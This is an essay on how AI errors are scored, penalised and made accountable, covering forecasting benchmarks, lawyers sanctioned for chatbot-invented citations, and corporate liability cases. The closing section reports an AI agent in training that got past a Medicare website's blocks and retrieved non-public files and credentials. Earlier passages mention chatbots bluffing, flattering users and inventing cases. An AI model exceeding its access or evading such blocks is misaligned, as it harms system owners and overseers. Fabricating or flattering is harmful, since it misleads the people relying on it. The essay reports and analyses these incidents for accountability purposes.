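A model that refuses every question can score well without getting anything right. A model can also score well with wrong answers if the marker is too generous. Several popular benchmarks use a language model to mark the answers, and Kalai and colleagues warn that it may accept a confident bluff. People can be too generous as well. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a chatbot's mistakes and it responded with flattery and other persuasion. If a person's approval determines the score, a model can score as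 well by persuading that person as by being right.

### Whether a training penalty is a sanction

Errors can therefore have consequences for a language model. During training, an error can change the model that made it, and the change usually lasts longer than a person's memory of a reprimand. But a sanction has to make its target worse off, and it is doubtful that this change does so.

A minus sign in the scoring rule is weak evidence that training punishes errors. With a threshold of 0.75, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. Dividing each score by 4 and adding 0.75 turns them into 1, 0.75 and 0. No response then loses points and abstaining earns a reward, but the best strategy is the same. A training method that rescales scores within each group, as GRPO does, would make the same adjustments to the model in both cases. The developer can therefore describe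 the same training run as punishing wrong answers or as rewarding abstaining.

A fine and a lost bonus can leave an employee with the same amount of money, and both can hurt, but only because the employee wanted the money. As far as anyone knows, a model doesn't want its points for anything. Training therefore still doesn't seem to meet Butlin and Viebahn's condition that a sanction must be bad for the one who receives it, and DeBardeleben has good grounds for calling retraining feedback without accountability.

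Even so, training can have some of the effects that people expect from sanctions. Deducting points for errors changes when a model guesses without teaching it any new facts, just as it leads a student to start leaving blanks. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment became more cautious when the question merely offered more credit for abstaining, although they had nothing at stake. They were still far too confident, but the remedy is better training, and it is hard to see what fear would add. This considerably weakens the deterrence argument, which assumes that caution requires having something at stake.

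Once its training is over, a chatbot is no longer penalised for errors such as giving a saver the wrong ISA limit. If the saver gave the answer a thumbs up, training a later model on that rating could even make the mistake more likely.

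## AI forecasters scored against what happened

Forecasting is close to the fairest test of the view that a good track record is enough to justify trust. An AI forecaster has nothing at stake, and it cannot improve its score by pleasing readers, because its forecasts are scored against what happens. Its training text cannot contain the answers either, because nobody knows them when it makes the forecast.

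### How the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, has a simpler form for yes-or-no questions than the one used in the intelligence agency's tournament. It squares the error on one outcome instead of adding the squares for both, so scores are half as large, and lower is still better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the next UK Budget will leave the £20,000 ISA limit alone. The forecaster scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the limit stays the same and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it changes.

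If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports r, the score to expect is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The report r does not affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero if r equals p and positive otherwise, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% can expect a score of 0.16 for reporting 80%, 0.20 for reporting 100%, and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

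A tax adviser who overstated his confidence to please a client, or understated it for fear of a complaint, could expect a worse Brier score. A scoring rule can therefore partly replace a sanction, even if the forecaster fears nothing, as long as somebody acts on the score. A developer can do that by training a model on the score or by keeping the version that scores best.

A forecaster can be honest and well calibrated but still unhelpful. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Their Brier score averages 0.21, and someone who can tell wet days from dry ones could get a much lower, and therefore better, score.

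### AI systems against expert forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems compete with each other and with a team of ten experienced human forecasters it calls Pros. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported projections that AI could overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of those questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots and compared them with the Pros' combined forecasts.

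The comparison uses a logarithmic scoring rule rather than a squared one, and this rule also rewards honesty. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), where both probabilities are the ones given to what happened. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average scores for six seasons. The last column converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the Pros thought 80% likely.

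| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The Pros' lead in the last two seasons is small enough that it could be due to chance. The teams may still differ in skill, since the spring result is compatible with a true score from −4.87 to 2.37. Individual Pros also did better than the team result suggests. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

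An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The questions covered about four months, and the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such tournament successes "more like exhibition results".

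The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions come from databases and cover data such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or forecast them. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that, on market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI had ranked above the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. On the benchmark as a whole, the institute could not distinguish the system's accuracy from theirs.

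The superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, and on different questions from Cassi's. To allow for this, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the data, that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 settled market questions, against 0.1003 for the market, a lead of 0.0173. Cassi led the market by 0.0220 on its own questions, so its margin over the superforecasters was less than 0.005.

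Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warned that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

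### The model and the software around it

A forecasting bot is a language model inside a program that controls what it looks up and how it uses the results. Cassi's program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything irrelevant or old. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

Metaculus also enters simple bots of its own, which give different models the same instructions and a summary of the news. In the instructions, Metaculus tells the model that it is a professional forecaster "interviewing for a job", but the job is imaginary, so the model loses nothing if it does badly. The model is also asked how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be yes or no.

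The best of these simple bots, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, was the only one of them to reach the top 20 in the spring tournament. The winner, GreeneiBot2, used several search services at once, took screenshots of the web pages that would settle the questions, and combined the results of repeated runs. Anyone can rent the leading models, so its maker did not need to own a better one. After an earlier tournament, Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concluded that once everyone uses leading models, choices about the surrounding software matter much more.

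Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, so the extra software in those systems is worth about six months of progress in the models. That software can be inexpensive to build. Jeffrey Liang, who built the bot that won the Metaculus Cup, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

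Some of a system's apparent skill may come from other people's forecasts. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus compared the benchmark's baseline models with and without this price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while simply copying the price would have scored 70.9.

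The bots have almost caught up with the Pros, even though only the Pros have reputations to protect. This is evidence against the idea that good judgement requires a forecaster with something to lose. Incentives still played a part through the people who built the bots, because outside developers competed for $50,000 in the spring tournament.

### Choosing the best of many

If all 274 bots in the summer tournament were equally good, and Metaculus tested each against the average with a 2.5% chance of wrongly calling it better, about seven would still seem to have beaten the average. Even if the bots differ in skill, the top-ranked bot's score partly reflects luck.

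Dominus looked for this effect among 527 ForecastBench entries. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did worse than the price they had been shown and none did reliably better. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the price. Dominus thinks it is fair to omit the correction for these two because other people had already singled them out. This reason is weaker for Cassi than for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi because it was at the top of the leaderboard, and the later test included many of the results that had put it there.

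It is better to choose the best forecasters on one set of questions and score them on another. Metaculus does this by picking its bot team using questions the Pros did not answer. Success stories from betting lack this safeguard, because people hear about the bettors who won. One of Preseen's developers, for example, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market.

Companies can also backtest a forecaster, which means testing it on events that have already happened. This is much quicker than waiting, but the answer can leak into the test if the model learned about the event in training or if a search finds a page written afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt several papers that claim a bot is as good as a superforecaster. One of those papers compared a language model with a human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions. The model's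 Brier score was 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd's 0.0952. The model beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after the researchers used a formula to improve its calibration, which they did not do for the crowd.

A forecasting record also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Among Metaculus's simple bots, the one using GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points in the spring, while the one using the newer GPT-5.2 with the same settings averaged 8.6. The difference may be luck, but these results don't justify a company in advertising the old score after it switches to the newer model. P. D. Magnus's complaint that chatbots are moving targets applies here too, although a tournament at least produces a new score every few months.

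### Questions outside the record

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a system built by the company FutureSearch took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system may be very good at forecasting the next four months, but nobody can score this answer until 2040.

Forecasts of long-term risks have the same problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score their forecasts on only 38 near-term questions settled by mid-2025.

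Forecasts of rare events are hard to judge even over a short period. Suppose each of 99 towns has a 1% chance of a serious flood this year, independently of the others. One forecaster correctly says 1% for every town and another says 0.1%. Their expected Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.00990 and 0.00998, and there is a 37% chance that no town floods, in which case the second forecaster scores better. But a council that used the second forecast to decide whether to buy flood barriers would underestimate its expected losses by a factor of ten. A good score on 99 questions, like 300 tax answers without an error, is weak evidence about anything that happens once in a thousand cases.

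A decision often depends on a conditional forecast, such as what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget. "The AI Forecasting Agenda" reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. The essay also says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, so forecasters with a good average score across many subjects can still make a consistent error in one of them.

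### When a well-scored forecast goes wrong

If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the forecast may not have been wrong, because one in five such events should happen. This makes a forecaster harder to hold to account than a chatbot that gets the ISA limit wrong. Only a run of forecasts can show that something is wrong, and a person who relied on one of them may have suffered a serious loss.

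That person may reasonably want an explanation, and AI forecasters can supply reasons. FutureSearch's system, for example, explained its 7% forecast by citing the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the cost of cleaning indoor air. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the reasoning of three companies' systems and tracks which questions have since been settled, so readers can check whether the reasons held up. This is more than many human advisers offer. But the official who acted on the forecast is the one who can be made to explain why she relied on it and whether she had prepared for the other outcome.

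A bot's forecasting errors are in some ways easier to correct than a person's. A developer can change the bot's instructions, give it only the information available before a past event, and see whether it does better, as often as necessary. Human forecasters can't retry a forecast this way because they can't forget what happened. But a developer may overreact to a single miss. If events that a bot calls 20% likely do happen 20% of the time, raising all those forecasts to 30% after one surprise would make the bot worse.

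Even a consistent error can be hard to fix. "The AI Forecasting Agenda" cites experts at the Forecasting Research Institute on bots that underestimate AI progress. They said that telling such a bot to assume fast progress just makes it give higher estimates on every question about AI, without working out what fast progress would imply. Other experts doubt that anything needs fixing. They think the misses may amount to one large error, since progress in different AI abilities tends to go together, and that forecasters may do better in future.

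How hard anyone looks for the fault in a bad forecast depends partly on who bears the loss. Hedge funds are among the quickest buyers of AI forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and a fund that loses its own money has good reason to complain or change supplier. The forecasting company Mantic has also worked for the British government. If a government relies on a bad forecast, much of the loss may fall on people who didn't know it had bought one.

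## Lawyers punished for citations that a chatbot invented

If a chatbot has nothing to lose, the obvious remedy is to hold a person who does have something to lose responsible for its output. A lawyer who signs a court document is already responsible for all of it, even if a junior colleague wrote it. Lawyers' use of chatbots has tested this rule since 2023. Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and a chatbot asked for such decisions may invent them, complete with judges' names and page numbers.

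### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz told ChatGPT to argue the point, asked for supporting cases, and then typed "show me more cases", and ChatGPT responded with cases it had invented.

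Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had known Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed his work was reliable. He read the document for style and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Castel couldn't find several of them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz put together excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, and LoDuca signed an affidavit presenting them to the court. Castel called the legal analysis in one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, "gibberish". The decision starts as a claim over a man's death and then becomes a claim by a passenger who couldn't board an overbooked flight.

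Schwartz also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and were in the main legal databases. In May he offered these answers as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him. In June he said that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the cases were fake. He also admitted that he had searched for Varghese and failed to find it.

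Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. But under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". LoDuca had made no inquiry, and Schwartz had kept quiet about a case he couldn't find. Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he could impose sanctions only if he found bad faith, which he did. He imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also made the lawyers and the firm write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. Castel said the penalty was meant to deter, and that the matter would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca first questioned the cases.

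Both lawyers had a great deal to lose. LoDuca's licence was at stake, but he did not look up a single case because he trusted Schwartz, who had just as much at stake and relied on ChatGPT, which had nothing at stake. Schwartz did ask ChatGPT whether the case was real, but a program that can invent a case can also invent an assurance that it is real. He knew of free websites where he could have looked up the citations.

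### Ayinde and the rulings of 2026

*Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment by Dame Victoria Sharp in the High Court of England and Wales, covered two similar cases. In one, a trainee barrister acting for a man seeking temporary housing cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's solicitor pointed this out, the barrister drafted a reply that called the problem "cosmetic errors". In the other, a solicitor for a man suing a bank for £89.4 million relied on legal research by the client himself, who had used AI tools. Eighteen of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and one of the fake decisions bore the name of the judge handling the claim.

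Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments. The same duty applies if they rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. A tax tribunal had suggested telling AI tools not to answer when unsure, but Sharp did not think this would materially reduce the risk.

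The barrister denied using AI for her research. Sharp concluded that she had either deliberately cited fake cases or untruthfully denied using AI, and that either would be contempt of court. The court did not start contempt proceedings, partly because of her inexperience and questions about her supervision, but it referred her to her regulator. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that hired her to pay £2,000 each. Sharp cleared a paralegal at the law centre who had passed on the council's letters and followed her supervisor's instructions.

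American appeals courts took a similar view in 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) complained that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training courses and warnings from judges. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) reports that the lawyer in *United States v. Farris* had used a research tool made for lawyers, but the Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must verify citations whatever tool they use.

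In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit sanctioned two immigration lawyers over non-existent cases, misattributed quotations and gross misrepresentations of real cases. The lawyers had blamed typing errors and repeatedly denied that AI was involved. According to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*, they eventually admitted that their brief writers had probably used AI without permission. Lowering the Bar's *Two More Lawyers Pay for Relying on Artificial "Intelligence"* quotes the court's statement that the duties of competence and accuracy "do not turn on the source of the error". The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months.

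Sanctions elsewhere range from a training course to the loss of the case. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from a dispute in which both sides had cited invented cases, and barred two of them from the district for two years. *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* (2026), in The National Law Review, describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a New York judge entered judgment against a client whose lawyer kept filing false citations. The client bore the heaviest consequence for documents the lawyer had signed.

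### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of these cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to count every fake citation in court filings.

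The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, an increase of about five a day. The October figure comes from Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data and has analysed the list. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI legal research, reports 2,203 cases in a public tracker that is probably the same list, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Vaquill AI counted 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. Only 116 of these 587 cases are marked with a professional sanction, and 158 list a sum of money above $1. The median sum is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000, though these figures mix fines with orders to pay the other side's legal fees.

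Most of the US cases on the list, 885 of 1,492, involve people representing themselves. They have no licence to lose, but courts can dismiss their claims or order them to pay costs. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that they are also the least likely to spot a fake, because they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases.

Sharp's judgment describes one of them, Mrs Harber, who appealed against a tax penalty in England and cited nine tribunal decisions that did not exist. She said a friend in a solicitor's office had provided them, and that it was "possible" AI had generated them. She had never heard of the free websites where she could have checked them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a chatbot may also build its answer on a user's mistake about the law, much as ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the saver's wrong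 figure of £25,000 for the ISA allowance.

### Whether the sanctions have worked

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity around *Mata* to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Willison (2025) later called this naive. The rising count seems to support him, but it could rise even if lawyers were becoming more careful. The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

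recorded cases = filings × share written with AI × share of those with an invented citation × share of those that a court catches and writes about

Sanctions are meant to reduce the third factor, the share of AI-assisted filings with an invented citation. If the number of filings stays the same while AI use triples and courts become twice as likely to catch a fake, the count will rise sixfold even if lawyers are as careless as before. If it rises only threefold, that share has halved.

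Sanctions can even increase the number of fake citations that are found. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, opposing lawyers have learned that they can claim the cost of exposing fakes, so they have more reason to look. Meanwhile, *Commit or Abstain?* cites research in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

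Researchers could find out whether lawyers have become more careful by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each year. This would measure how common invented citations are, including those that courts miss. Filings from before ChatGPT would show how often lawyers got citations wrong without it. The researchers would also need to know which filings involved AI, perhaps by using courts that require lawyers to disclose it. To separate the effect of sanctions from that of publicity or better software, they could compare courts that introduced heavy penalties at different times.

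The best evidence so far about deterrence comes from individual cases, and it is discouraging. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* included invented citations in his response to an order about invented citations. A Louisiana lawyer whose clerk caught fabricated quotations in a draft asked the chatbot Claude to fix them and filed the result without reviewing it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Both lawyers had been warned, and it is hard to believe that a larger fine would have stopped them. These cases are not typical, however, because a lawyer who read about *Mata* and started checking citations would never appear on Charlotin's list.

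The usual fines also give lawyers only a weak financial reason to check their citations. Suppose checking every citation in a filing takes 40 minutes and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so the check costs $200. Against a $3,000 fine, it pays for itself only if the chance of being fined without it is more than one in 15. A lawyer who thinks the chance is one in 100 would expect to save only $30 in fines. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher quoted by Bloomberg Government, suggests that it may take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. But many lawyers would pay far more than $3,000 to avoid a public finding that they had misled a court, so that finding probably deters them more than the fine does. As in the experiments on accountability, the threat helps only if it makes someone check.

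### What a signer can check

All these rulings require whoever signs a filing to verify it. That is reasonable for invented cases because anyone who knows where to look can check whether a case exists in a minute or two, often for free. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a New York judge rejected a lawyer's claim that she had checked her citations by hand, because a check would have exposed every fake instantly. Lawyers can make this check without understanding how the chatbot works, and editors of scientific journals can look up invented references in the same way.

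Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer than checking whether the case exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a genuine citation proves little by itself, because the decision may come from the wrong court or concern a different point. As a small example, the appendix to the *Ayinde* judgment correctly cites *Mata* but says that Castel imposed $5,000 on each of the two lawyers and on the firm, when he imposed one penalty of $5,000 on all three together. To catch the mistake, someone has to read to the last page of a 34-page order, because looking up the case's name would not reveal it.

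Checking a chatbot's work can also take as long as doing the work. A New Mexico lawyer used ChatGPT to summarise the trial of a client who was appealing a murder conviction, and then filed a brief with testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The state's supreme court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (2026). He could have found the invented witnesses by searching the transcript for their names. But if the summary had left out the one witness who helped his client, he would have had to read the whole transcript to notice, which is the work the summary was meant to save him.

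If reading the transcript takes 40 hours, a lawyer who reads it all to check the AI summary saves no time, while one who signs without reading saves a week. Requiring a signature then does little to prevent errors and mainly settles who takes the blame, which may be someone who had no realistic way to find the mistake. A Delaware judge faced a milder version of this problem with a local lawyer who had received a filing at the last minute. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found he and two colleagues had broken professional rules, but fined only the colleagues. The local lawyer had also accepted responsibility, which probably helped.

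A lawyer could make the summary easier to check by asking for the page and line behind each statement, though this would not reveal what the summary omitted. Measuring how often the tool leaves out something important requires testing it on transcripts that people have already read closely. A lawyer with one murder appeal can't run enough of these tests, but the company that sells the tool can, and it could accept liability for the omissions that remain.

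## Companies made to answer for what their AI said or did

A court can hold a company liable for its chatbot even if the company is unwilling to accept liability. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel.

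Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. An update might have protected later customers, but Moffatt still had no refund and took the airline to a small-claims tribunal.

### Why Air Canada had to pay

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had been careless in making the statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

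Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

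He awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was for the fares and the rest was interest and fees. Based on the ticket prices in his decision, the fares should have come to $670.88. He made two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour, which anyone can find because he published his calculations.

An award this small gives an airline little financial reason to improve its chatbot. If only one misled customer in 50 went to the tribunal, each wrong answer would cost the airline about $16 on average, and each misled customer would lose about $650. Bad publicity probably costs an airline more than the award does.

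Air Canada might also have done better with more preparation. It relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers did not have to decide whether such terms could protect it. Air Canada also did not explain what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt's conversation was shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have been an older kind that gives prewritten answers.

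### Why OpenAI did not have to pay

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit unrelated to Walters, and the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused him of fraud and embezzlement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes Walters's suit as apparently the first to claim that a chatbot had produced defamatory content.

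In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, as MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports. The journalist also admitted he had not believed the claim about Walters, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

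The journalist who read the false claim did not believe it. The warnings matter more than his disbelief for later cases, because Cason also asked what a reasonable reader in his position could have concluded. If a company is sued over a chatbot's false claim that a reader did believe, it might use the same warnings to argue that a reasonable person would have known better.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman calls the suit "bogus" but reads the ruling as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with "actual malice". In American defamation law, this means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. If other courts agreed that such steps rule out actual malice, even fairly weak precautions might protect a developer from claims that require it. The court also rejected the idea that a company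 is liable for every hallucination simply because its model hallucinates.

Differences in the facts help reconcile the two rulings. Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, while the journalist did not believe ChatGPT. Air Canada could also have checked the chatbot's answers against its own refund policy before any customer asked, whereas OpenAI could not have checked in advance everything ChatGPT might produce about every radio host.

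Still, a general warning gives users little help, because it accompanies right and wrong answers alike. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compares companies' descriptions of their chatbots with their disclaimers. For example, Microsoft compared its Bing chatbot to a research assistant and then told users to double-check the facts before making decisions. A saver who followed that advice would look up the ISA limit himself every time and hardly need the chatbot. If such a notice is enough to defeat a legal claim, a company can protect itself more cheaply by writing one than by reducing its chatbot's errors.

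### The Medicare portal

Air Canada and OpenAI both had to answer for something their AI said or did. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics to answer a research question OpenAI had given it about government spending on medicines for skin conditions.

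The website blocked some of the agent's requests, but "the AI agent found a way around those blocks," Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the government described the direct impact as minor.

The Medicare breach took place on 18 June, but OpenAI learned of it only when it reviewed old training runs after the Hugging Face break-in in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

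| Date in 2026 (Australian time from August) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the website offline |
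| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI told the agency about the breach 84 days after it happened and at least 29 days after recording it. The company sent the news by email to an address meant for security tips from the public. The government was slow too, since the warning to the prime minister's office came nine days after the email.

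OpenAI's account also changed. In the September email it reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its public statement on 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that had relied on the email alone would have underestimated the breach. Early findings are often incomplete, so the change need not mean that anyone was hiding something.

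On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Chief executive Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon conceded that OpenAI's response was "not good enough" and that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. He said it had first wanted to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that, according to Kwon, staff did not go straight to ministers because they had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

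Kwon said OpenAI would now notify people even when it had only partial information. It had also begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. He said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

The hearing met most of Bovens's requirements for accountability. A committee questioned a senior representative of the company, heard his explanation and judged the company's conduct. But the committee could do this only because OpenAI had reported itself. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email.

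So far, OpenAI has mainly faced embarrassment and expense. The company said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing past training runs, and it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, in The Business Times, reports that it also promised support for the affected agencies, money for cyber defences and an Australian task force. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

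OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report them, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 for mandatory reporting and an AI safety regulator that can impose penalties.

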